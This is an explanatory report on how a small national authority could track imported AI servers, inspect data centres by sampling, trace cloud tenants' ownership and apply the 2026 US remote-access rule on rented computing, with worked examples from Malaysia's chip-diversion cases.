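The chemical weapons regime already links controlled chemicals to customs codes. India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the NACWC, describes an official handbook that does this. NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) covers 2,236 chemicals that states have declared since 1997. A government that wanted something similar for chips could add national digits to customs code 8471.50 to identify servers above a set total processing performance (TPP). That is probably the cheapest reform available to a small authority, although it relies on importers to describe their goods truthfully.

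A search of import records for servers can miss shipments declared under other descriptions. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, declared as "computer components", in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October, officers at the same airport seized 30 more, declared as "electric components" (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026).

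The two seizures also show why an official can't turn values into counts. Officers valued the 72 servers seized in June at 52.9 million ringgit, or about 0.73 million each, and the 30 seized in October at about 50 million, or 1.67 million each. At the June price, the October shipment's value would imply 68 servers instead of 30. The batches may have held different chips, and prices also vary with memory, networking and the reseller's margin.

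Counts can also disagree because offices use different units. One office may count servers and another accelerators, which differ by a factor of eight at the example facility. The factor is larger with newer hardware. NVIDIA's 72-accelerator rack contains 18 separate computing trays, so clerks could accurately record the delivery of one rack as 1, 18 or 72 items.

Goods in transit shouldn't be in the ledger. A crate waiting in a free zone for its next flight hasn't legally entered the country, and usually nobody files an import entry for it. If a clerk records the arrival of sixty servers in transit as an import and no one records their departure, the sixty servers will later appear to be missing.

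Repairs steadily add small errors. Suppose 2 percent of the example facility's 8,000 accelerators fail in a year. The operator would send 160 modules abroad under warranty and receive 160 replacements with new serial numbers. The total would stay the same, but 160 lines on the original serial list would no longer match the machines. A replacement may also come with a nominal value and the description "spare part, no charge", which makes it easy to overlook.

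Timing can also make import records and declarations of installed equipment differ, even when both are correct. Servers that arrive on December 20 may sit in a warehouse until the building's power connection is ready in March. An import ledger that closes on December 31 includes them, but a declaration of installed equipment on the same date does not. The authority should set one closing date for all its records and ask separately about anything in storage.

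### How often states' own records fail to match

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, exporting and importing states each declare their trade in listed chemicals, and the OPCW compares the declarations. OPCW guidance (2022) calls a difference between them a "transfer discrepancy" when it exceeds the annual declaration threshold for that chemical.

Discrepancies are very common. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* gives OPCW figures for 2019, when states declared 1,603 transfers of chemicals in the second and third schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Of these, 817 were above the threshold, and 581 of the 817 (71 percent) showed a discrepancy. The discrepancies involved 92 states, more than twenty years after the convention came into force. The rates in earlier years were similar.

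Servers should be easier to reconcile than chemicals because they come in whole numbers and carry serial numbers, whereas a chemical may travel in mixtures and by the ton, and states declare only a national total for each one. But the chemical regime has had decades to work out customs codes and reporting rules, including guidance that the WTO describes as an effort to make importers and exporters report in the same way, so a first attempt at a chip ledger could easily do as badly.

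A small authority can copy how the OPCW responds to discrepancies. The OPCW has a standard reply form for them, and it wrote the 2022 guidance to help states identify and report the causes. Operators would probably answer a routine form faster and more candidly than a letter that reads like an accusation.

### Sixty missing servers

Suppose the example facility opened this year in a country that previously had no H100-class servers. The official has matched customs entries to invoices and found 1,100 imported servers. Customs officers confirmed that 40 later left the country under export permits. Nobody has reported any retirements.

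| Line | Servers | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 0 | 0 |
| Imports | +1,100 | +8,800 |
| Exports with permits | −40 | −320 |
| Retirements | 0 | 0 |
| Should be on the floor | 1,060 | 8,480 |
| Operator's declaration | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Unexplained | 60 | 480 |

A power estimate can't resolve this, because 60 servers are well within its margin of error. The servers still matter because, at 40 percent utilization, their 480 accelerators perform about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At that rate, they would pass the 10²² FLOP reporting threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about 15 hours and its 10²⁴ FLOP prohibition threshold in about two months. At the prices of the two Malaysian seizures, they would be worth between 44 and 100 million ringgit.

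There are many innocent explanations, and for each one the operator should be able to produce a particular document:

| Possible explanation | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Still in crates | Warehouse receipt, then a count of the crates |
| Kept as spares | Asset register, then a look at the shelves |
| Abroad for repair | Manufacturer's return number and the temporary export entry |
| Moved to another domestic site | Delivery note and the other site's register |
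| Owned by a tenant and left out | Hosting contract and the tenant's serial list |
| Ordinary servers under the same tariff code | Packing list with model numbers |
| Same consignment entered twice | Air waybill number on both entries |
| In transit, recorded as an import | Onward waybill and the free zone's exit record |
| Never delivered | Carrier's delivery record or an insurance claim |
| Scrapped | Destruction certificate with serial numbers |

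The authority can start with the explanations it can check without the operator. Customs officers already hold the files that would show whether the gap comes from duplicate entries, misrecorded transit or ordinary servers, and an official could probably check them in a day or two. The official should then ask the operator for the serial numbers of the 60 servers before suggesting any reasons for the gap. An operator who knows where the machines are can usually list them without help, and a suggestion such as "perhaps they're in storage" gives the operator an answer to repeat.

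With serial numbers, the authority can check an operator's explanation for a gap between the count and the import records. If the operator says 25 servers went back to the manufacturer, the manufacturer can confirm or deny each return. Without serial numbers, the operator could use the same 25 machines to account for one gap this year and another next year.

If inspectors instead counted 1,120 servers where the records allow 1,060, the most likely causes would be a missed import entry, a consignment described as components, or smuggling into the country. The totals can also match when servers are missing. An operator who had secretly sold 60 servers could declare 1,060 and fill the empty slots with dummies, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. The declaration would then match the import records, and only a visit would reveal the problem.

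### How many servers to inspect

Checking all 1,000 servers would take two people about a month of full working days at ten minutes a machine. A random sample takes far less time, and there is a standard approximation for its size:

**n = (N − (d − 1)/2) × (1 − b^(1/d))**

- **N** is the number of servers on the list.
- **d** is the number of false entries that the authority wants to be able to catch. An entry is false if the server is missing, is a dummy, or doesn't contain the accelerators on the list.
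- **b** is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. For 95 percent confidence, b is 0.05.
- **n** is the number of servers to inspect.

The formula comes from the probability that a sample of n servers misses all d false entries. The sample misses the first false entry with probability 1 − n/N. If it does, it misses the second with probability 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on down to 1 − n/(N − d + 1) for the last. The probability of missing all d is the product of these terms. The terms are nearly equal, so one can replace each denominator with the average, N − (d − 1)/2, which turns the product into a single term raised to the power d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

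With 50 false entries among 1,000, the first bracket is 1,000 − 24.5 = 975.5. The second is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 0.0582. Multiplying them gives 56.7, so the authority inspects 57 servers. Other cases, again at 95 percent confidence:

| False entries among 1,000 | Servers to inspect | Hours at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 5 |
| 50 | 57 | 10 |
| 10 | 258 | 43 |
| 5 | 450 | 75 |
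| 1 | 950 | 158 |

Catching a small fraud takes much more work than catching a large one, so the authority has to decide how small a fraud it cares about. One way is to estimate how much computing the missing servers could do. At 40 percent utilization, the accelerators from 50 servers would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 73 days, and those from 10 servers would need a year. If the threshold is near 10²⁴ FLOP, a sample of 57 at each visit seems a reasonable starting point. If negotiators choose 10²⁷, even 50 missing servers would be of little concern.

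Repeated visits make small frauds easier to detect. A random sample of 57 has only about a 45 percent chance of including at least one of 10 false entries. Four visits spread over a year, each with a fresh random sample of 57, would raise that chance to about 90 percent if the fraud lasted all year. That takes 228 inspections in total, compared with 258 for 95 percent confidence in a single visit.

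These figures assume that inspectors recognize every dummy server they examine. If they spot only 80 percent of dummies, the required sample rises from 57 to 71. If they only read stickers, and the stickers are good copies, no sample is large enough to detect the dummies.

The authority should also draw the serial numbers at random by computer on the morning of the visit and reveal them a batch at a time. Nobody should move a server until the inspectors have finished. Otherwise, the operator could move a few real machines from hall to hall ahead of the inspectors.

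One false entry doesn't prove fraud, because a technician may have recently swapped a machine and not updated the list. The inspector should ask for the repair record and enlarge the sample.

Sampling from the list can't find the 60 servers missing from it. To find unlisted machines, inspectors have to pick servers at random on the floor and look for them on the list. Financial auditors check in both directions because a list can include items that don't exist or omit real ones. As part of the floor check, inspectors walk through every room, including those marked "storage".

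### What to check at the rack

For each server in the sample, an inspector could work through these steps:

1. Confirm that the hall, row, rack and slot match the list.
2. Read the serial number and model on the chassis, and photograph the label.
3. Ask a technician to run the manufacturer's management tool, which lists each accelerator's model and serial number. There should be eight, and they should match the serial list.
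4. Have the server run a short, heavy computation while someone watches the rack's power meter.
5. Note any empty slots, missing network cables or signs that somebody has recently opened the case.

The third step relies on software that the operator controls, and a determined operator could make it display anything. Newer accelerators allow a stronger test. An H100, for example, can sign a random number supplied by the inspector, using a secret key installed at the factory. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, so a copied sticker isn't enough to pass. The technician should unplug the server's network cables before the test so that a real chip elsewhere can't supply the signature.

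The inspector should also ask to see inside two or three servers per visit. Counting eight modules takes a minute once the machine is out of the rack, but taking it out interrupts a tenant's work, so operators will resist doing this often. The serial number on each module may be under a heat sink that only the manufacturer's technicians should remove. In most cases the power test is a good substitute, because a chassis without accelerators can't draw as much power as eight working ones unless it contains some other large load.

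An inspector needs to know what a normal server looks like, which commands to ask for and what their output should be, but doesn't need an engineering degree. A customs officer could probably learn this in a few days, with a specialist on call for the signature test.

### Malaysia's missing import column

Malaysia's government has been trying to build much of this ledger under US pressure. Its police began investigating in April 2025, after US allegations that companies were diverting advanced chips through the country. They looked at whether Malaysia was a transit hub and whether local proxy companies were involved, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026).

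On July 14, 2025, the trade ministry, MITI, began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin (*Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025). The legal basis was a catch-all clause that requires companies to give at least 30 days' notice before moving an unlisted item that they know or have reason to suspect will be misused. MITI described the permits as a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the country's list of strategic items.

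Malaysia's permits cover exports but not imports, which were recorded only in ordinary customs entries. The permit requirement made the two airport seizures in 2026 possible, because the servers were about to leave without permits. But these records weren't enough to calculate how many accelerators should be in the country.

The gap became a political problem in November 2026 over allegations that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the Singapore-based cloud computing firm Megaspeed, had helped channel NVIDIA chips to Chinese users. On November 12, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that the government was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips. Companies planning a data center would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of GPUs they were bringing in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor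 data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Johari had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix at that point. He said he couldn't see which law would apply if the firm bought GPUs for use in its own data centers.

A day later, his ministry told reporters that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and was working with customs to find out whether the companies had re-exported any of the chips they imported (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). It was also working with authorities in Singapore and the United States (AsiaOne, *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*, 2026). This is the ledger calculation for a single importer, which subtracts the chips that left from the chips that came in and compares the result with what is there now.

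Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could save the Malaysian authorities a lot of work, but a firm that Megaspeed pays isn't independent. Officials would still need to compare the census with import entries and the manufacturer's serial numbers, and inspect a sample themselves.

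Cases in the region can involve large amounts of hardware. Singapore charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain NVIDIA accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight accelerators, the total would be over 7,300, nearly as many as at the example facility.

Later in November, the US tightened its controls on chips for several countries, including Malaysia. It also put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its trade blacklist. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that Malaysia would carry out its own review, under domestic law, of chips brought into the country or routed through it. The government also planned to notify all 117 approved data center projects of the US requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia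 seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Some of the 117 were still under construction, so officials could not work out the number of servers from the list of projects. NVIDIA stopped shipping chips to Southeast Asia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). If the halt lasts, it might make the count easier, since few new servers should arrive while officials establish how many are already in the country.

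On December 1, Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of the chip importers. He asked how "they expect us to enforce" without knowing who was bringing in the chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that officials wanted the names so that they could track shipments in a public registry and check that nobody was secretly sending the processors on. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) also attributes the difficulty of enforcement to the lack of proper records on chip customers. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that five days later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim called the US restrictions quite worrying but said the situation was under control for now, and that two ministers would assess the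 impact.

Malaysia has a functioning customs service but had to ask another country who its importers were, probably in part because of the tariff codes. Malaysian customs must have entries for most of the servers that came in legally. But those entries are filed under codes that also cover a lot of other equipment, and under the names of whichever companies handled the import. Finding the AI servers afterward means opening invoices one at a time. A requirement to report the chip model and quantity on arrival would have avoided most of this work.

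Malaysia has a large semiconductor trade with the United States and enough data centers for Washington and NVIDIA to take its requests seriously. A smaller country that sent the same request might wait much longer for an answer. But its ledger would also be much shorter. If the example facility's 1,100 servers came in consignments of 50, the official would have 22 sets of papers to read.

### Registries and location checks

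Reconstructing a ledger from old invoices is slow, so most proposals would have states keep a chip registry from the beginning. A registry records the serial number, owner and location of each accelerator or server, and the owner has to report every move. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty includes such a registry. Malaysia's proposed disclosure rules would be lighter. A company would disclose its number of GPUs when it applies to build, but the figures would soon be out of date unless the law also required updates.

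A registry lists only what owners reported, so the authority needs a way to check that the chips are at their listed locations. Avellar and Grunewald compare three methods. On-site inspections work well but take a lot of labor, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports. Video inspections, in which an auditor directs someone carrying a camera on site, are cheaper, but the operator can stage the scene or use AI to fake the feed. The third method estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a message.

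The delay-based check works because signals can travel only so fast. A trusted server at a known location (a "landmark") sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark times the round trip. Light in glass fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 3 milliseconds can't be much more than 300 kilometers away. An operator can make a chip look farther away by adding delay, but can't make it look closer. Each millisecond that the chip and the network equipment spend on processing adds about 100 kilometers to the possible distance.

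This is good enough to show that a chip isn't on another continent, but it is less useful to a small country with close neighbors. Data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor are within a few dozen kilometers of Singapore, which changes the signal delay by well under a millisecond, so measurements from a landmark on one side of the border could easily place a chip there when it is on the other side. Avellar and Grunewald also note that the method reveals little about chips being shipped or stored before installation.

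| Method | What it establishes | Main weakness | Cost to a small authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | What owners say they have, and where | Only as honest as the owners | A database and a clerk |
| On-site inspection | That sampled servers exist and work | Covers one site on one day | Several staff days a visit |
| Video inspection | That something matching the list was on camera | Staging and fake video | A few hours |
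| Delay-based check | That a working chip is within some distance | No answer from a chip without power | Landmark servers and outside technical help |
| Manufacturer's monitoring | What the manufacturer's software reports | A foreign company holds the data | An agreement with the manufacturer |

Manufacturers have begun to track accelerators themselves. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out accelerators) outside the US to use its free monitoring tool. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring program to become official partners. The monitoring data could become a small authority's most valuable independent record, because it wouldn't depend on customs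 forms. But the authority would need a legal right to see the data, or at least NVIDIA's cooperation, and chips from other makers or unofficial resellers might never appear in it.

Officials can also check earlier in the supply chain. Wasil and colleagues cite the US State Department's Blue Lantern program for arms sales, in which officials check some buyers before granting a license, some before shipment and some after delivery. The researchers also propose looking for surges in imports that far exceed what declared facilities need. In a country with one or two AI data centers, an official could do this with a monthly customs report and a telephone. A shipment of 200 servers to a company with no data center would stand out.

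Avellar and Grunewald suggest combining methods, with delay-based checks as a first screen and visits when something looks wrong. That order suits the United States, whose chips are spread around the world. A small authority with one large site an hour's drive away would probably do better to keep a registry, visit the site every quarter and leave the landmarks to the manufacturer or the inspectorate. Delay-based checks also wouldn't find the 60 missing servers if they are unpowered in a warehouse or have been smuggled abroad and kept offline, because the checks only work on servers that respond.

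## Finding out who uses rented computing power

An official who has counted the servers at the example facility still doesn't know who uses them. The operator may train its own models on them, rent them out by the month, or rent them to a company that rents them out again. To find out, the authority has to read contracts, bills and logs, most of which belong to companies that would rather not disclose their customers' names.

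### From the landlord to the user

Up to six parties can stand between a building and the people who use the computing inside it. Each usually knows its direct customer but no one further down the chain.

| Party | Role | Whom it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Owns the building, supplies power and cooling | Whoever rents the space |
| Equipment owner | Bought the servers, sometimes only to lease them | Whoever pays the lease |
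| Cloud operator | Runs the servers and sells access | Each account holder |
| Reseller | Buys access in bulk and sells it in smaller lots | Its own buyers |
| Tenant | Runs its work on the servers | Its own customers |
| Tenant's customers | Use an app or a model | Often not even the country the servers are in |

One company often fills several of these roles, but they can also be separate. In Sydney, the landlord GreenSquare opened a campus on a former IBM site where a cloud company, Sharon AI, is taking capacity, according to the trade publication DCD's *GreenSquare launches first phase of data center campus in Sydney, Australia*. GreenSquare's power bill could show an Australian official that Sharon AI's machines were busy, but not who was using them. The tenant can also be a very large company. The AI developer Anthropic signed a $45 billion computing agreement with the cloud operator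 Nscale in August 2026 and was in talks for another, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*. Anthropic sells access to its models, so its customers also use the computing power it rents.

The authority can set all this out as a ledger of users, in which the lines must add up to the number of servers declared. Suppose the operator of the example facility supplies this list:

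| User | Servers | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's own work | 300 | 38.0 million |
| Tenant A | 70 | 8.9 million |
| Tenant B | 150 | 19.0 million |
| A reseller | 400 | 50.6 million |
| Idle or under repair | 80 | 10.1 million |
| Total | 1,000 | 126.6 million |

The reseller needs attention first because it accounts for 40 percent of the site, and the operator may be telling the truth when it says it doesn't know who the reseller's buyers are. The authority therefore needs a legal power to ask the reseller who they are, and to ask those buyers the same question if they resell too. Requiring every reseller to pass its buyers' names up the chain to the operator would be less work.

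### What each kind of rental leaves on record

Companies rent out computing in four main ways, which differ in how much of the machine the provider still controls.

| Arrangement | What the provider can see | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Space in the building | Power per rack, visitors, deliveries, cables leaving the room | Lease, power bills, door logs, cable orders |
| Whole servers | Which servers, for how long, their power and network traffic | Order forms, invoices, allocation log |
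| Shared virtual machines | All of that, plus how busy each accelerator is | Usage records, job scheduler |
| Access to a finished model | The account, the volume, and technically the requests and answers | Account file, access logs |

In colocation, the tenant rents space and brings its own servers. The landlord has no password to them and may not know what model they are. But it knows how much power each rack draws and who has entered, and it usually has to approve any cable that leaves the tenant's room.

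A tenant that rents whole servers installs its own software, so the provider monitors the machines from outside that software. The provider knows which servers it handed over and when it got them back. A management chip on each server also reports power use and temperature without the tenant's help.

The provider can see more when customers rent virtual machines, because it controls the hypervisor, the program that divides each server among customers. Large sites also have a job scheduler, which assigns work to machines and logs who requested each job, how many accelerators they asked for, and when the job started and ended. This log is probably the most useful record at the site, but an official should ask who runs the scheduler. A tenant that rents whole servers usually runs its own, and then the provider has only the allocation log.

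Customers of a finished model send requests and get answers back, but they never control an accelerator. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI models in use, finds that commercial platforms already have many of the monitoring tools a regulator would want. These tools cover less when customers resist or run models on their own machines. Customers of a finished model generally can't use the service to train a large model of their own, so they matter less to a small authority. In most cases it can treat the company that runs the model as the user of the servers.

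### Checking a customer

Banks must verify customers' identities before opening an account, and several proposals would extend these "know your customer" checks to computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that large providers log all use against verified identities and refuse large amounts of computing to unverified customers. Regulators would inspect the customer files, usage logs and system settings. This suits a small office because the provider does the checks and an official only has to sample them.

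A check has to establish who the tenant is, which company is at the top of its chain of ownership (its ultimate parent), and what it uses the machines for.

To check a customer's identity, the official should compare its legal name, registration number and address with the company registry, not with a copy the customer supplied. Providers also hold payment details and the IP addresses from which people log in. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud* that customers can fake much of this information but can hardly alter the billing record of which hardware they used and for how many hours. A provider's files are therefore much better evidence of how much a customer used than of who the customer is.

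Tracing a tenant's ownership takes longer. Suppose a holding company abroad owns 60 percent of the tenant, and a company in a third country owns 60 percent of the holding company. The company in the third country controls the tenant because it can outvote the other owners at both steps, even though multiplying the shares gives 36 percent, which looks like a minority stake. An owner with much less than half the shares can also have control through special voting rights or the power to appoint directors.

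A parent company's headquarters may not be where it is registered. Several large Chinese technology companies have a parent registered in the Cayman Islands but managers who work in Beijing or Hangzhou. An official would check where the executives work and the head office listed in the annual report.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters use commercial platforms, such as WireScreen, that search corporate filings for hidden links. A small authority could also subscribe to one, although a platform with old or patchy data will miss a well-built chain of shell companies. Unlike a cloud company, the authority can ask the tax office and the company registry for files that the public can't see.

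To check use, Avellar and Grunewald would compare the customer's stated use with its line of business. They rate this check low for effectiveness, because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a front company in a plausible business. A gap between the customer's spending and its income is harder to explain. One hundred servers hold 800 accelerators, which cost about $1.15 million a month to rent at an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour. If the customer's accounts show sales of only $500,000 a year, somebody else is paying, and the official should find out who.

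All of these checks describe the customer on the day it signs. Its ownership may change later, so the contract should require the customer to report any change of control, and the provider should repeat the checks at least once a year.

### What a provider can learn without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial computing providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and compared what providers collect with what a regulator would need. They concluded that providers can likely determine, without opening a customer's files, how much computing the customer used and broadly what type of work it ran.

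The quantity comes from a multiplication that Avellar and Grunewald also use in their proposal for audits of cloud companies:

**FLOP = peak rate per accelerator × utilization × seconds × number of accelerators**

The bill shows how many chips the tenant rented and for how long, and the chip's specifications give the peak rate, but utilization is uncertain. A tenant that had 800 H100s for 30 days could have performed at most about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 8.2 × 10²³ at 40 percent utilization. The prohibition threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 10²⁴ FLOP, lies between the two, so the authority can't tell from the bill alone whether the tenant could have broken that limit in practice.

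Counters on the chips can narrow the range if the provider has access to them. But even an exact total covers everything the tenant ran in the month, so it is only an upper limit for any single job. The same total could come from one large job or fifty small ones.

Network traffic, like power load, can indicate the type of work being done. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to have regular patterns of traffic between servers and little traffic to the internet. Providers already keep some of this data to find faults and tune their services. Heim and colleagues also cite a classifier that identified which of ten model designs an AI job used with 95 percent accuracy, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs.

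They are cautious about that figure because researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and because an error rate of 5 percent may be far too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to the government. More recent work looks better. The chip-counter classifier built by Rahman and Tajdari, which suits a provider watching its tenants, was still more than 90 percent accurate when they trained it on one model of data-center chip and tested it on another.

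A classifier is best used to check what customers have already declared. Heim and colleagues describe a process in which the provider lists the hardware configurations big enough for serious training, asks anyone who wants one to state its purpose, and runs the classifier only on those customers. If the result doesn't match the stated purpose, the provider asks the customer about it. At the example facility, it might ask a tenant who declared a chatbot service why its machines have exchanged almost no data with the internet for three weeks.

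### What stays hidden

By design, providers normally can't see a customer's code, training data or settings. Their contracts promise that staff won't look at customer data except to keep the system running or when the law compels them. So a provider may be able to tell an official that a customer trained a large model, but not whether it was a language model for customer service or one for designing weapons.

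Recent accelerators, including the H100, support "confidential computing", in which the hardware keeps a customer's code and data encrypted and isolated so that even the provider's own administrators can't read them. The provider still knows which machines the customer has, how long it has had them and how much power and network capacity they use. Confidential computing therefore does little to hinder checks on who rents how much, but it seriously hinders any plan that depends on reading customers' code or data.

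The same hardware might eventually help the authority, because it can sign a statement about what ran inside it. A tenant could, for instance, prove that it used a particular dataset without handing over the data. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated this in commercial use, and a small authority shouldn't plan on building it.

Providers also can't see whether two of their customers are working together. Scher and Thiergart argue that a verifier facing a hostile state should assume that all of a cloud company's customers might be working together, splitting the work among them at the same time or one after another. That assumption is probably too suspicious for everyday use in a friendly country, but it explains why ownership matters so much, since coordination is easiest to prove when two accounts have the same parent company.

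### The US rule as a legal test

Since November 19, 2026, US export law has applied a numerical test that depends on who uses a data center's computing power. A small country doesn't enforce US law, but a treaty limit on rented computing would need most of the same parts as this test.

Until then, the controls largely didn't cover renting. In 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that its export rules didn't apply to providing computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that couldn't legally buy an H100 could often rent one in another country. The new rule is meant to stop buyers from getting around the chip controls this way, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*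 (2026).

The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to export, re-export or transfer covered chips when the party doing so has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing, directly or indirectly, to or for a company headquartered in a listed country. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. The list consists of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

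"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so it takes 759 of them to exceed the threshold. Operators usually rent these chips in servers of eight, so the practical threshold is 95 servers, or 760 chips. That is less than a tenth of the example facility. Fewer servers are needed with newer chips. NVIDIA's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 42 servers of eight are enough.

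Several details of the rule affect what an official would have to look for:

- The threshold applies to one data center or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. Exporters who see warning signs must ask about them, and can't protect themselves by avoiding the answer. Data centers must also check their customers for direct or indirect ownership or control from a listed country.
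- A change of use counts. If an operator bought its chips legally and later rents more than 12 million TPP to a covered company, it needs a license at that point.
- Data centers that already provided this much before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue.
- Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see in online shops and social networks, are exempt. A tenant could claim this falsely, so an official would want to see the shop or the social network.

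In the rule, the Commerce Department also warns other governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Possible penalties include import restrictions and tighter licensing of chips. A host government would benefit from knowing who rents large amounts of computing power in its country before US officials ask.

### One hundred servers at two sites

Suppose Tenant A, which rents 70 servers at the example facility, also rents 30 from the same operator at a smaller site across town. Tenant A is a local company that trains language models, but its ultimate parent is headquartered in a listed country.

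| Site | Servers | Accelerators | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example facility | 70 | 560 | 8,861,440 |
| Smaller site | 30 | 240 | 3,797,760 |
| Together | 100 | 800 | 12,659,200 |

Neither site reaches 12 million alone. If they are linked, the total does, and the operator needs a license to go on providing the computing. An official would establish this in roughly the following order:

| Question | Where to look | Answer here |
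|---|---|---|
| Are the chips covered? | Model numbers, export classification | Yes, H100s |
| Where is the ultimate parent's headquarters? | Registries, group accounts | A listed country |
| Are the sites linked? | Network diagram, scheduler, storage settings | Yes, one scheduler serves both |
| How much capacity does the tenant have? | Allocation logs for both sites | 12.66 million TPP |
| Does an exemption apply? | Contract, tenant's declared use | No |
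| What did the operator know, and when? | Customer file, correspondence | The parent's name is in the file |

Ninety-four servers come to 11.9 million TPP, and miscounting by six would reverse the answer. No power reading is that precise, so the official has to work from the allocation logs.

Invoices can be misleading because TPP measures capacity at a given time, while an invoice usually shows a total for the month. A tenant that rented 60 servers for three weeks and 100 for the fourth would be billed for 47,040 server-hours, the same as if it had rented 70 servers for all four weeks. The invoice would not show that the tenant's peak was over the threshold, because its average was well under it.

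TPP also doesn't measure how long the tenant keeps the machines. A tenant with 90 servers stays under 12 million TPP, but in a year at 40 percent utilization could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nine times the draft treaty's prohibition threshold. A treaty that limits training runs would therefore need the authority to track both TPP and the length of the rental.

Tenants could also stay under the threshold by splitting their rentals. Two subsidiaries of the same parent might each rent 50 servers, or 6.3 million TPP. Morrison Foerster lists the aggregation method among the points companies may want to raise in comments to BIS. Until the method is clearer, a cautious official would total the computing power rented under each ultimate parent, and also the total rented by all tenants from listed countries.

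An operator could also cut the connection between its sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves these customers from the rest. This isn't necessarily evasion, because a tenant whose groups of 70 and 30 servers can't work together loses some of the capability the rule is meant to deny it, although it can still run two smaller jobs.

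Renting from two unrelated companies is harder to detect, since each provider has records only of its own customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and give a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. The same idea would work for capacity. With warnings at half and at 80 percent of 12 million TPP, a provider would alert the authority when a tenant reached 48 servers and again at 76. Tenant A's 70 servers would set off the first warning, and the authority could then ask whether it rents from other providers.

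Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies share such information with each other, as banks do to detect fraud. In a country with two large data centers, the authority can simply collect both customer lists and compare them. It can't see what the tenant rents abroad, so it would depend on other national authorities or the inspectorate for that.

### The skills involved

Little of this is computer science. Most of it is reading contracts, tracing ownership and understanding networks.

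Someone reading a rental contract for this purpose would skip most of the price terms and look for the right to resell, the right to move work between sites, and any option to expand. A tenant with 70 servers and an option on 30 more could cross the 12 million threshold without signing anything new. The confidentiality clause also matters because it normally makes an exception for legal demands, and the official's letter has to fit that exception.

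Tracing ownership means ordering extracts from foreign registries, reading group accounts, often in translation, and drawing the ownership chain on one page with a source for each link. Investigators of money laundering and tax evasion do this every day, so it helps to be able to consult one. The allegations about Speedmatrix and its parent Megaspeed show the kind of chain an official could face. A difficult case may take weeks, and sometimes the trace stops because a registry won't answer.

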